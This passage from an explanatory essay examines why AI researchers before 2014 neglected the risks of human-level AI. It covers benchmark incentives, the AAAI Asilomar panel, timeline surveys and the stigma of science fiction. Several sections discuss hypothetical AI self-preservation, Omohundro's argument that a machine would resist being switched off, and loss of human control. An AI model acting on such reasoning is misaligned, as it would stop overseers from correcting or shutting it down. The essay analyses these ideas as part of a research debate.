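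This evidence concerns competition between methods for making AI more capable. If a new learning algorithm had trouble getting attention because its first scores were poor, a paper about the consequences of human-level AI, with no algorithm or score, presumably had more trouble. But the reported narrowing was most severe after 2014, so it can't explain much of the earlier lack of attention to those consequences.

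*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined what 100 highly cited machine learning papers said about the value of the work. According to a summary by Gururaja and colleagues, the papers avoided discussing what society needed or what harm the work might do. Highly cited papers are a good guide to what a profession rewards but a poorer guide to motives, because an author who leaves out possible harms may be following convention or may not be able to think of any.

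In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes that most of the research at a major AI conference is technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem. He says researchers believe this is where they can be useful and "win respect in the eyes of their scientific peers", whether or not they think the philosophical questions about AI are important. If he is right, researchers' silence about superintelligence doesn't show that they thought the subject foolish.

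Students learn the same priorities. A typical introductory AI course, including Conitzer's own, spends a little time on a philosophical puzzle such as John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a manual to write convincing replies in Chinese. Students discuss whether anything in the room understands the language, and so whether a machine could, but not what might happen if people built a very capable machine. The course then moves quickly to techniques for writing programs, such as one that plays Connect Four.

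Conitzer also describes the reaction to a talk that Bostrom gave at the AAAI conference in Phoenix in February 2016. On a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni got supportive laughs by pointing out that the talk had contained no data, though he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Etzioni had co-written the 1994 call to arms on preventing software agents from doing harm, so he is unlikely to have thought the whole subject worthless. Thomas Dietterich, the association's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. The question was reasonable, but researchers who require an experiment before they will discuss a danger rule out any danger that nobody knows how to test.

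Conitzer had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, so he was more sympathetic to the subject than most of his colleagues. He was also describing 2016, when researchers had already begun to argue about superintelligence in public, but the rewards he described had existed for much longer.

### What benchmarks put right

Before benchmarks, researchers could easily claim successes that were hard to check. Computational linguists would finish a grant, declare its problems solved and ask for money to attempt something more ambitious. By 1988 researchers were hearing that all the problems of syntax had been solved, though programs still had trouble with the much easier job of labelling words as nouns or verbs. Presenting a paper on labelling took some courage, since it meant admitting that the earlier claims were false. Reviewers also tended to favour papers from their own school of thought.

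Reputation mattered less when researchers were judged by a common test. Liberman points out that newcomers could start more easily because the organisers supplied a well-defined task and the materials for it. Some of the researchers interviewed in 2023 were enthusiastic about the change. One said that comparing results had "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and others thought it had helped the field drop elegant methods that didn't work very well.

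Liberman writes that by 2010, several decades of minor improvements had made speech recognition and machine translation useful for many purposes without any major breakthrough, which many well-informed people had not expected. Pierce had thought that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence, and that engineers should wait for the science. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to work on protein structure prediction that had far outperformed earlier methods on a long-running benchmark.

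*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an introduction to the subject, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had advised keeping test data locked away, because people who see it repeatedly will accidentally fit their programs to it. Machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet, and the method mostly worked anyway.

AI researchers in the 1990s focused on benchmarks to avoid confident claims that nobody could check. An open-ended debate about superintelligence in 1990 might well have produced more of these claims, and several of the better-known writings on the subject before 2014 contain them. Benchmarks were a remedy for bad evidence about how well programs performed, but they gave no reason to think that questions without a score were unimportant.

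### Whether rewards explain the neglect

Rewards explain the behaviour of junior researchers best. Suppose a doctoral student has time for three projects and needs at least one publication to get a job. If each benchmark project has a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent. If the student instead studies the consequences of human-level AI, and each study has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but if the real ones were similar, a sensible student would choose the benchmarks, even one who thought the other question mattered more.

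Benchmarks may have prolonged the neglect of human-level AI's consequences, but they didn't start it. The field's founders worked for thirty years before Wayne's programme began, many of them with long-term funding that didn't depend on test results, and they gave those consequences almost no attention.

Researchers also published plenty of work that had no benchmark score. The NIPS conference, for example, was mostly theoretical until fairly recently, and reviewers could check the proofs. The lack of an agreed way to check answers, whether by a score or by a proof, may therefore have held back work on the consequences of human-level AI. Even this doesn't explain the weak response to Weld and Etzioni's paper, which contained an algorithm that reviewers could check.

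Tenured professors could have spent a year studying the consequences of human-level AI without losing their jobs, though they might have lost grants. Nilsson and the other eminent critics of narrow research had this freedom, but they mostly used it to call for more capable machines.

The explanation is weakest for professional bodies. A learned society doesn't need to win grants or get its papers past reviewers, and it can appoint a committee to study where a field is heading. The National Academy of Sciences set up Pierce's committee on machine translation, which assessed the prospects of a whole branch of research without a benchmark and persuaded the government to change its policy. AAAI was able to hold a similar discussion about the long-term future of AI with its 2008–09 panel, but by then the field was more than fifty years old.

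These bodies could also have changed the rewards. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that DARPA had both the authority and the money to make the Common Task Framework the norm. A funder or society that cared about the consequences of AI could have paid for fellowships, or set aside part of a conference for papers on the subject, without spending much. Conitzer reports that someone at a February 2016 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science called for a tenth of the AI research budget to go to studying AI's effects on society. Sinick and his co-author estimated the NSF's 2011 AI programme at $56 million. A tenth of that, $5.6 million, is more than three times what Farquhar thought the specialist organisations spent in 2014.

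Conitzer expected that AI researchers, whose funding was already tight, would not welcome the proposal. Self-interest might explain why a profession would reject such a plan, but hardly any existed before 2014. The people who led the societies and advised the funders had mostly made their careers under the existing rewards, and may have come to share the standards behind them. They may also have believed that human-level AI was too far away to need a committee. If so, that belief was the more basic cause, and the reward system's main effect was to leave younger researchers who disagreed with little chance to act on their disagreement.

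### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks still largely determine which machine learning research is rewarded. In an article revised in August 2026, Freiesleben and Zezulka describe winning on benchmarks as the field's "iron rule": researchers mostly justify a new algorithm by showing that it beats the best existing score. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be the main unit of value in machine learning, gives a similar description but criticizes the practice. It cites evidence that many reported gains are fragile. Training the same program twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores, and the difference can be larger than the reported improvement. A large test set doesn't solve this problem, because it can show that one trained program is better than another without showing that the method behind it is better.

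Benchmarks also go out of date much faster than they used to. Language researchers worked on labelling parts of speech for about twenty years, but by 2023 they were used to programs mastering a new test within a few years, or even months.

DARPA introduced common tasks to replace grand promises with limited, practical goals. Researchers later began to treat scores on collections such as ImageNet as evidence of progress towards general abilities in vision or language. They had been embarrassed to mention such general goals, but the scores made them respectable again. Raji and colleagues object to this use of benchmarks because they think no fixed set of examples can measure such a broad ability.

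For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. The academics generally accepted public benchmarks as a measure of research progress, but people who built products or advised on policy often found them inadequate for important decisions. A company could decide not to release a model because it scored poorly, but a high score did not guarantee a release.

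Hardy and colleagues also found that the mere existence of a benchmark can make a research subfield grow. Safety research can benefit too. Once someone has written a test for, say, whether a program obeys an instruction to stop, a student can improve the score by two points and publish the result. But such a test measures existing programs, and a student who asks what would follow from human-level AI still has to persuade reviewers by argument.

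## Why most researchers thought the question could wait

In 2008 AAAI, the main professional body for AI research, appointed a committee to consider the long-term effects of its members' work. The committee's discussions are the best record from before 2014 of why well-informed researchers thought they could leave the consequences of human-level AI to later researchers. They and their colleagues mostly argued that human-level AI was too far off to study usefully yet. Some also saw no particular reason to think it would be dangerous.

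### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AAAI elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as its president in 2007. According to Khatchadourian, the association had paid almost no attention to the social effects of AI until then. Horvitz had been friendly with I. J. Good, who called many of his own thoughts "partly baked ideas". Horvitz noticed that people outside the field were now studying Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine like a Bible. He thought that even if scenarios like Good's were crazy or improbable, researchers should find out whether they could do anything to prevent a bad outcome.

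Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired a panel of 25 people, listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. They included Oren Etzioni, Thomas Dietterich and Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford. The members talked by email and phone for several months. On 21 and 22 February 2009, nineteen of them met at Asilomar on the Californian coast, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering.

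In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) write that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. They liked the association with the biologists' 1975 meeting there but didn't want to make much of it. The biologists had recently learned to modify genetic material and had halted some of their own research, so they needed answers urgently. AI researchers, by contrast, openly described their field's progress as somewhat disappointing.

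The panel worked in three groups.

| Group | What its members discussed | Research the panel favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns and control | Popular hopes and fears about the long run, including an intelligence explosion and loss of control | Ways to understand and verify everything a complex system might do |
| Shorter-term challenges | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and use of AI by criminals and hostile governments | Programs that protect privacy, explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly back to people; security research before the crimes occur |
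| Ethical and legal issues | Who is liable when an autonomous system does unforeseen harm; machines that seem to have feelings | Joint work with ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars |

The panel as a whole doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The first group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and focusing on shorter-term problems that people could act on.

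Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms, to help them judge how likely it was. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to reassure people, because if researchers had not yet defined the event well enough to estimate its probability, they had little basis for announcing that it was low. Horvitz and Selman record the panel's doubts but little of the reasoning behind them, which is understandable in a short summary but leaves a critic little to examine. Khatchadourian mentions some of the open questions, such as whether software can rewrite itself thoroughly without breaking down. No programmer had yet written code that could substantially improve itself.

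David McAllester, who led the long-term group, disagreed with the general mood. He told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99 per cent certain that people were safe for fifty years, because "that feels like hubris to me". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow talked to McAllester that summer and reported the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester would not predict when computers would out-think people, but said that it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

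Selman remembered the prevailing attitude as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." Most of the panel therefore seem to have thought the question would never arise, which is a stronger view than thinking it could wait.

The attempt at reassurance did not go well. On Sunday 26 July 2009, The New York Times covered the panel on its front page in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The article opened with a robot that could plug itself in, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and Predator drones, but went on to report that the researchers had "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences.

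The study ended after a year. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that many of its topics were too large for a single meeting. So in early 2014, five years after the meeting, he proposed a permanent programme to Stanford University. His list of subjects for the programme includes loss of control, and he wrote that people's anxieties about this needed attention "even if they are unwarranted".

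### When researchers expected human-level AI

Surveys from before 2014 show that researchers disagreed considerably about whether human-level AI was centuries away. If nearly all of them had believed it was, that would explain much of the neglect.

In 1972, Donald Michie polled researchers in or near machine intelligence, and more than half expected human-level machines within fifty years. He also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it "substantial", according to his summary, quoted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). A large minority of these researchers therefore saw a serious danger, but hardly any research on it followed.

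The next notable poll took place in July 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. Participants voted with wireless devices on when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". They also voted on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them.

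| Earliest date | Machines simulate every aspect of intelligence (123 votes) | People understand the brain well enough to simulate thought (89 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 18% |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 10% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 21% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 29% |
| Never | 41% | 21% |

On the first question, only 23 people chose a date within fifty years, which strongly supports the idea that researchers thought human-level AI was remote. On the second, asked the same day, 44 people did. Understanding how to build something differs from having built it, but the gap also suggests that "every other aspect of human intelligence" was a very demanding standard. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats two cautions from Muehlhauser, that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have taken the first question to be partly about consciousness.

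Two smaller surveys drew on people with a special interest in the subject. At the 2009 AGI conference, 21 participants estimated that a machine had an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 and of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a conference in Oxford, and the median estimate for human-level AI was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from late 2012 and the first half of 2013, was the most careful. They asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and avoided the phrase "human-level". Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and give the years by which they thought such a machine would exist with 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability. The dates below are medians.

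| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants at two AGI conferences in December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
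| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Participants in the AGI conferences, who were already committed to building general AI, gave 42 per cent of the replies, so the dates in the bottom row are probably too early for the field as a whole. The most cited authors are a better guide to mainstream opinion, though only 29 of them replied. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 4 per cent did for the 50 per cent date and 16.5 per cent did for the 90 per cent date.

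People who thought the idea foolish may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided and the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 others who had not answered and got three more replies. Two came from highly cited authors, who expected human-level AI earlier than their group had, but two replies are too few to conclude much from.

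Even with these reservations, many researchers gave dates within a working lifetime. The most cited authors saw a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI by 2024, when someone aged 30 in 2013 would be 41, and an even chance by 2050, when that person would be 67. If somebody did build such a machine, their average probability of a bad long-run outcome was 21 per cent, including 8 per cent for an existential catastrophe. These beliefs gave them some reason to study the consequences, but almost none of them did, so a belief that human-level AI was remote cannot explain the neglect by itself.

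Many respondents may have had no settled belief before they opened the questionnaire. A respondent could type "2050" in a few seconds without committing to anything. One anonymous respondent wrote in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that the point of studying AI was to help people improve their own intelligence, and added, "I have no interest or opinion about the above questions."

### "Eons away"

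Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early—A.I. is eons away". Etzioni thought that most computer scientists would accept that human-level AI could exist in a million years, and that nobody responsible expected anything like it within five or ten years. The disagreement was about the rate of progress, and he wanted to see evidence about that.

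Etzioni had written a brief paper on these questions decades before, presumably the call to arms that he and Weld published in 1994, and had concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. If so, he had stopped doing the work he had called for because the problem seemed remote, rather than because of embarrassment or a lack of benchmarks.

In 2016 Etzioni surveyed AI researchers on when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". He described this as beyond the foreseeable horizon and took it as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had not asked whether it was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. They pointed out that by the same reasoning people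 should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date either, since he thought the dates in his own survey gave too little weight to late arrival. Etzioni replied that scientists must assess claims about risk with data, and that his article had offered some. But his data covered only when superintelligence might arrive, not whether it would be dangerous or how long it would take to prepare.

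Russell also questions whether experts can tell that a breakthrough is far away. His example is Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, who said on 11 September 1933 that anyone hoping to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within 24 hours. Russell took the title of his 2014 essay for the website Edge, *Of myths and moonshine*, from this story.

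Rutherford's judgement was sound for the method he knew, which was to fire particles at atoms and hope to hit a few. Einstein compared this to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Szilard saw that if an atom released two neutrons when struck by one, each of those could strike another atom. The number of atoms struck would double at every step, reaching about 10²⁴ after eighty steps. Rutherford's objection did not apply to this method, but he threw Szilard out when Szilard came to discuss it.

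The story is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds. Russell chose it because the expert was wrong, but more AI experts, beginning with Simon, have been wrong because they predicted advances too early. The 24 hours also cover only the time Szilard took to have the idea. He did not demonstrate the splitting of uranium by neutrons until March 1939, and nobody exploded a bomb until 1945. A gap of five to twelve years would have given AI researchers some warning, though not much if they needed decades to prepare. The story does defeat the confident version of the argument, which treats an expert's inability to see a route as good evidence that nobody will find one soon.

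A small example from AI came in October 2014, when the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a program that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the program didn't understand what it saw.

### Making safe what nobody can design

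A second reason for waiting applied even if human-level AI was not far off. Engineers usually make a thing safe by studying how it works, and nobody in 2009 knew how a human-level machine would work. The biologists of 1975, by contrast, already had a technique to regulate. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms from those he knew, and that he saw no path by which the software people were then writing could "turn evil". He said the problem was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively.

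Russell answers that researchers already know one relevant feature of the design. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he describes the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People can't specify everything they care about completely and correctly, so a sufficiently capable machine will pursue the wrong objective very effectively. A chess program and a much more general machine could both follow the standard model, so researchers can look for alternatives to it without knowing which algorithm will first reach human level.

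This answers the claim that there was nothing to study, but the original argument still has some merit. An engineer can know that a machine has an objective without knowing where the objective is stored or how to inspect it. The AAAI panel came close to a sensible middle position when it recommended research on verifying complex systems in general, which would be useful whatever the eventual design.

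### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng is best known in this debate for a comparison he made in the same interview. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in hundreds of years people might have colonised Mars and be dying there of pollution, which would then be a pressing issue, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was more concerned about machines displacing workers.

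He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he said he didn't object to other people setting up committees on the subject but did not want to join one (Fortune, 2016). He had already been on one, and had gone to Asilomar, but this evidently hadn't persuaded him that the subject deserved more of his time.

Russell objects that the time to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. He also thinks Mars is the wrong comparison, because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. In his view, a better comparison would be a project to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what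 people would breathe when they arrived.

Real asteroid policy is a closer parallel to AI than Russell's example, in which the decision is easy because the asteroid's course and arrival date are known. Khatchadourian reports that NASA spends $40 million a year to find out whether any significant comet or asteroid is heading for the Earth, though none is. This is about 23 times what Farquhar thought the specialist AI organisations spent in 2014. A government can evidently pay astronomers to watch for a remote danger without believing it is close, and nobody accuses the astronomers of panic.

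### Machines without drives

Some researchers thought the question could wait because they expected human-level AI to be harmless. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who ran AI research at Facebook, argued that "there is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." In his view, evolution gave people such drives, and a machine would lack them unless somebody built them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained that stories of robots deposing their masters project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

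Russell replies with Omohundro's argument about self-protection, that death is not bad for a machine in itself, but it is hard to achieve an objective if you're dead. He gives the same answer to people who say that anyone could switch a dangerous machine off, since a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too.

Brooks objected that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell answers that the program might understand this perfectly well. If its makers left something that people value out of its goals, damage to that thing does not count as a problem under those goals.

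LeCun was right about the systems he was building, which had no instincts and little opportunity to resist anyone. Omohundro's argument applies only to machines that consistently pursue an objective. But LeCun's claim also covered machines that did not yet exist, and anyone who says that nobody can study the design of a future machine has no basis for saying what it will lack.

An older version of this optimism is that the control problem may not be hard. Herbert Simon agreed that people would need to keep a computer's goals in line with their own, but added, "I am not convinced that this will be difficult." At the Royal Society in 2015, Bostrom complained that people tended to think the problem was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself, and that both beliefs excused them from making any effort.

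### When the work would have had to begin

Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. He still wanted to start work at once because he thought that ensuring a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination. To put numbers on the asteroid argument, if the work takes 25 years, it has to start at least 25 years before human-level AI arrives to be finished in time.

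| | 10% date | Start by | 50% date | Start by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, 2012–13 | 2022 | 1997 | 2040 | 2015 |
| The most cited authors | 2024 | 1999 | 2050 | 2025 |

People who wanted to be 90 per cent sure of finishing in time should therefore have begun in the late 1990s, while those content with an even chance could have waited until 2015 or 2025. It would be unfair to blame anyone for not starting in 1997, because these dates depend on a survey from 2013, but by 2013 researchers could have done this subtraction themselves.

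On the same figures, delaying the start of a 25-year programme from 2013 to 2023 would add about 14 or 15 percentage points to the risk of finishing too late, if the probability of arrival rises evenly between the survey's dates. A programme that began in 2013 and ended in 2038 would have had a 46 per cent chance of finishing too late on the whole sample's estimates, and a 32 per cent chance on those of the most cited authors. Starting in 2023 would raise these to 59 and 47 per cent.

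The result depends heavily on the length of the programme, which nobody knew. If ten years were enough, the starting dates for the 10 per cent case move to 2012 and 2014, and researchers who had not started before then were not late. The result also depends on whose forecast is used. At AI@50, 100 of the 123 voters thought that machines would not simulate every aspect of human intelligence before 2056, if ever. On that view a 25-year programme could start in 2031, so waiting was consistent with the forecast. Waiting is hardest to explain for those who gave a date like 2040 or 2050 and thought the outcome might well be bad.

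### The case for starting later

The best argument for delay came from Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom's institute and took the danger seriously. He wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) to help people decide when to do which kind of work. He begins with what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less anyone can know about it, so early researchers may spend ten years on the wrong risk or on the wrong part of the right one. They may also work hard to solve problems that later tools would make easy, or do what mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

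Ord still thought that choosing a direction, acquiring skills and recruiting other people were worth more if done early, because their benefits accumulate. An hour spent on recruitment might eventually produce a hundred hours of labour. He thought early work of this sort might be worth ten times as much as the same effort later. AI researchers who were waiting had mostly not done this early work either. They had trained very few students in the subject, and the leading societies had set up no lasting programme.

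The 25-year calculation also rests on an assumption about serial depth, Ord's term for how much of the work has to be done in sequence. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth. If safety research is like this, adding people will not speed it up much, and an early start is essential. If it consists of many separate pieces, 250 person-years of work could take ten people 25 years or a hundred people two and a half. Ord was less certain about this than about any other consideration, and the business examples he knew suggested that the steps that had to be done in order would take a couple of years rather than decades. Nobody had done enough safety research to know which was true, and doing more was the only way to find out.

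One reader replied that a movement needs real research to gather around, because if you only talk about doing research, "you attract people who like to talk about research". Ord had already conceded in his essay that early technical work might make the subject academically credible enough to attract many more researchers, or might show whether the risk was believable.

The history of the early work partly supports him. Proposals tied to a particular design became outdated. Yudkowsky has disowned most of what he wrote before 2002, and Weld and Etzioni's protected conditions suit a planner that lists its steps in advance, which a neural network generally doesn't do. Weld and Etzioni's broader aim, to specify and verify safe behaviour formally, stayed relevant for longer. The AAAI panel reviewed work of this kind, and Horvitz put it on Stanford's agenda in 2014.

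Descriptions of the problem stayed useful longest because they did not depend on how anyone would build the machine. Russell was still using Omohundro's reasoning against LeCun in 2019. Dafoe and Russell wrote in 2016 that Wiener had stated the central difficulty clearly in 1960 and that nobody had yet solved it. Wiener's description took one lecture and Omohundro's took one conference paper, so even researchers who expected human-level AI to be fifty years away could have done much more work of this kind.

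## The association with science fiction and futurism

Bostrom told Khatchadourian that superintelligence had traditionally been a subject for cranks. His examples were the popular media, science fiction and perhaps "a retired physicist no longer able to do serious work" who writes a popular book instead. He thought this did a lot to explain why academics had written so little about it, since none of them wanted colleagues to mistake them for that sort of author. Bostrom had an interest in this explanation because it made his own book look like the first serious treatment, but people with less to gain describe the same fear.

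### How the subject passed to outsiders

In the 1990s, much of the discussion of superintelligence took place in an online group run by the Extropy Institute in California. Its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to change the human body and mind radically. They hoped to end disease and even death, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and they wanted superintelligent machines to help. Bostrom discovered the group in 1996 as a graduate student, and a year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic. Yudkowsky was also a member before he founded the Singularity Institute. Anders Sandberg, who later worked for Bostrom at Oxford, compared the group's debates to those of the early Surrealists. He meant this as praise, but the comparison was unlikely to reassure computer science departments.

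Khatchadourian thinks AI researchers helped create this association when they gave up the goal of general intelligence, because they left outsiders free to imagine what a general machine might do. The dates fit this account. Turing, Wiener and Minsky were among the most eminent people in computing when they wrote about machines getting out of control, and few colleagues would have taken them for cranks, although Good had already noticed in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. The association with science fiction and futurism came later, after most of the profession had stopped talking about general intelligence.

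The best-known outsider was Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* became a best-seller in 2005. He predicted that people would merge with machines in the foreseeable future. Many AI researchers who heard the word "singularity" probably thought of Kurzweil long before Omohundro's argument about drives, and the Singularity Institute kept the word in its name until 2013. By then the institute mainly warned of catastrophe while Kurzweil was mainly hopeful, but a researcher who had read neither could easily have missed the difference.

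Newspapers strengthened the association. When Cambridge academics announced their plan for a centre on existential risk in 2012, some British papers called it a "Terminator" centre, after the film in which machines try to exterminate humanity. Khatchadourian remarks that both sides were caricatured, with headlines about either doom or a reprieve, because the argument took place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals. As late as 2023, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by AI researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, opened by calling the danger a well-known Hollywood plotline. Bostrom himself dislikes science fiction.

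The films also spread a weaker argument than the one Wiener and Omohundro had made. A film robot usually becomes conscious and turns against its makers. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without doing either. A researcher who pointed out that software has no hatred had rebutted the films' argument, but could easily think this rebutted Wiener's too.

### Why the bad reputation lasted

A subject with this reputation can stay disreputable even if everyone behaves sensibly:

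1. People discuss it on email lists, on blogs and in popular books, where no referee checks the arguments.
2. Academics see that work published there will not help them win promotion, and that colleagues may class them with the other contributors, so most of them stay away.
3. Experts rarely criticise what the outsiders write, so good arguments and bad ones circulate side by side.
4. The next academic to look at the literature finds it poor, and decides that the subject is poor as well.

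To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 people write about superintelligence and five of them are careful. A busy professor who picks up an unknown author's essay has a one-in-twenty chance of finding something worthwhile, and is right to put it down. If twenty more careful scholars joined, the chance would rise to 25 in 120, or about one in five, and the professor might start reading. But the first newcomers would have to publish while the chance was still one in twenty, and colleagues would judge them accordingly. Serious scholars could therefore stay away even if the professor were not prejudiced.

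Several researchers have described something like this. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006. He described saying so as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles", according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 Slate Star Codex post that collects such statements. McAllester wrote on his blog that most academics in computer science "dismiss any talk of real success" in AI. Russell reported that senior people who had never publicly shown concern were telling him privately that the field needed to take the matter very seriously. His report is second-hand, but if it's right, AI researchers were less united than the public record suggests.

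The same post is also evidence that the penalty was limited. Besides Davison and McAllester, it lists prominent researchers such as Richard Sutton, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Marcus Hutter and Murray Shanahan, who had all spoken or written about superintelligence and still had distinguished careers. Discussing the subject evidently didn't ruin the careers of established researchers. But the list includes only prominent people, so it can't show how many doctoral students had the same thoughts and kept them to themselves.

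An association with science fiction does not always discredit a subject. Two Hollywood films about objects from space hitting the Earth came out in 1998, and astronomers went on cataloguing asteroids as before. They had craters and orbits to measure, and their work was accepted as astronomy. Fiction probably does more harm when people have little else to judge the subject by.

### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983 for scientists' efforts to describe science in a way that excludes some other activity, often to protect their authority or funding. Gieryn noticed that they change the description to suit the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, stressed the practical usefulness of science when contrasting it with religion, but theory and disinterested curiosity when contrasting it with engineering. A boundary drawn in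 this way may still be sensible.

In 2015, after Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all said that advanced AI worried them, *Popular Science* published a response titled "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". The article, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, said that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence, and described them as people who struggle to make systems work at all.

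This definition reasonably excludes Gates and Hawking, since neither had any special knowledge of AI. But it should include McAllester, whose research strongly influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, and Davison, who invented a system that lets a moving camera map its surroundings and locate itself on the map. Both took superintelligence seriously, so the article's claim about what genuine researchers believed was true only if it left out some researchers who met its own definition.

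The description of a proper authority also changed. The blog's author recalls that in about 2007 most people told him to come back when anyone believed in the danger "besides random Internet crackpots". Once famous physicists and businesspeople did believe in it, people told him that only experts in AI counted. These are one sympathiser's memories, and different people may have given the two replies. The change is still similar to Tyndall's, because it came when a new kind of rival appeared.

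Like the journalist who wrote the *Popular Science* article, some researchers placed the subject outside science. Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that it was a mistake even to call the disagreement a debate. He thought it was about religion. People were using an end-of-days story to cope with the human condition, he said, and "one does not want to criticize other people's religions". Anyone who accepts this description can decline to examine the argument out of politeness. Etzioni, however, also gave other reasons for his doubts and answered critics such as Russell in print.

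Engineers who build AI systems know more than Hawking did about how far those systems are from human level, so a reader with little time could sensibly prefer Ng's opinion on that point. Their experience is less helpful for predicting what a human-level machine would do. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex also thinks the quarrel between insiders and outsiders was exaggerated, because the leading people worried about AI agreed with the sceptics that nobody knew how to reach human-level AI and that a ban on AI research would be foolish.

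All this happened after famous people had made the subject hard to ignore. Before 2014, researchers had less need to publicly separate their work from science fiction and futurism, because they did not have to read the blogs about it.

### Why philosophers and others did not take it up

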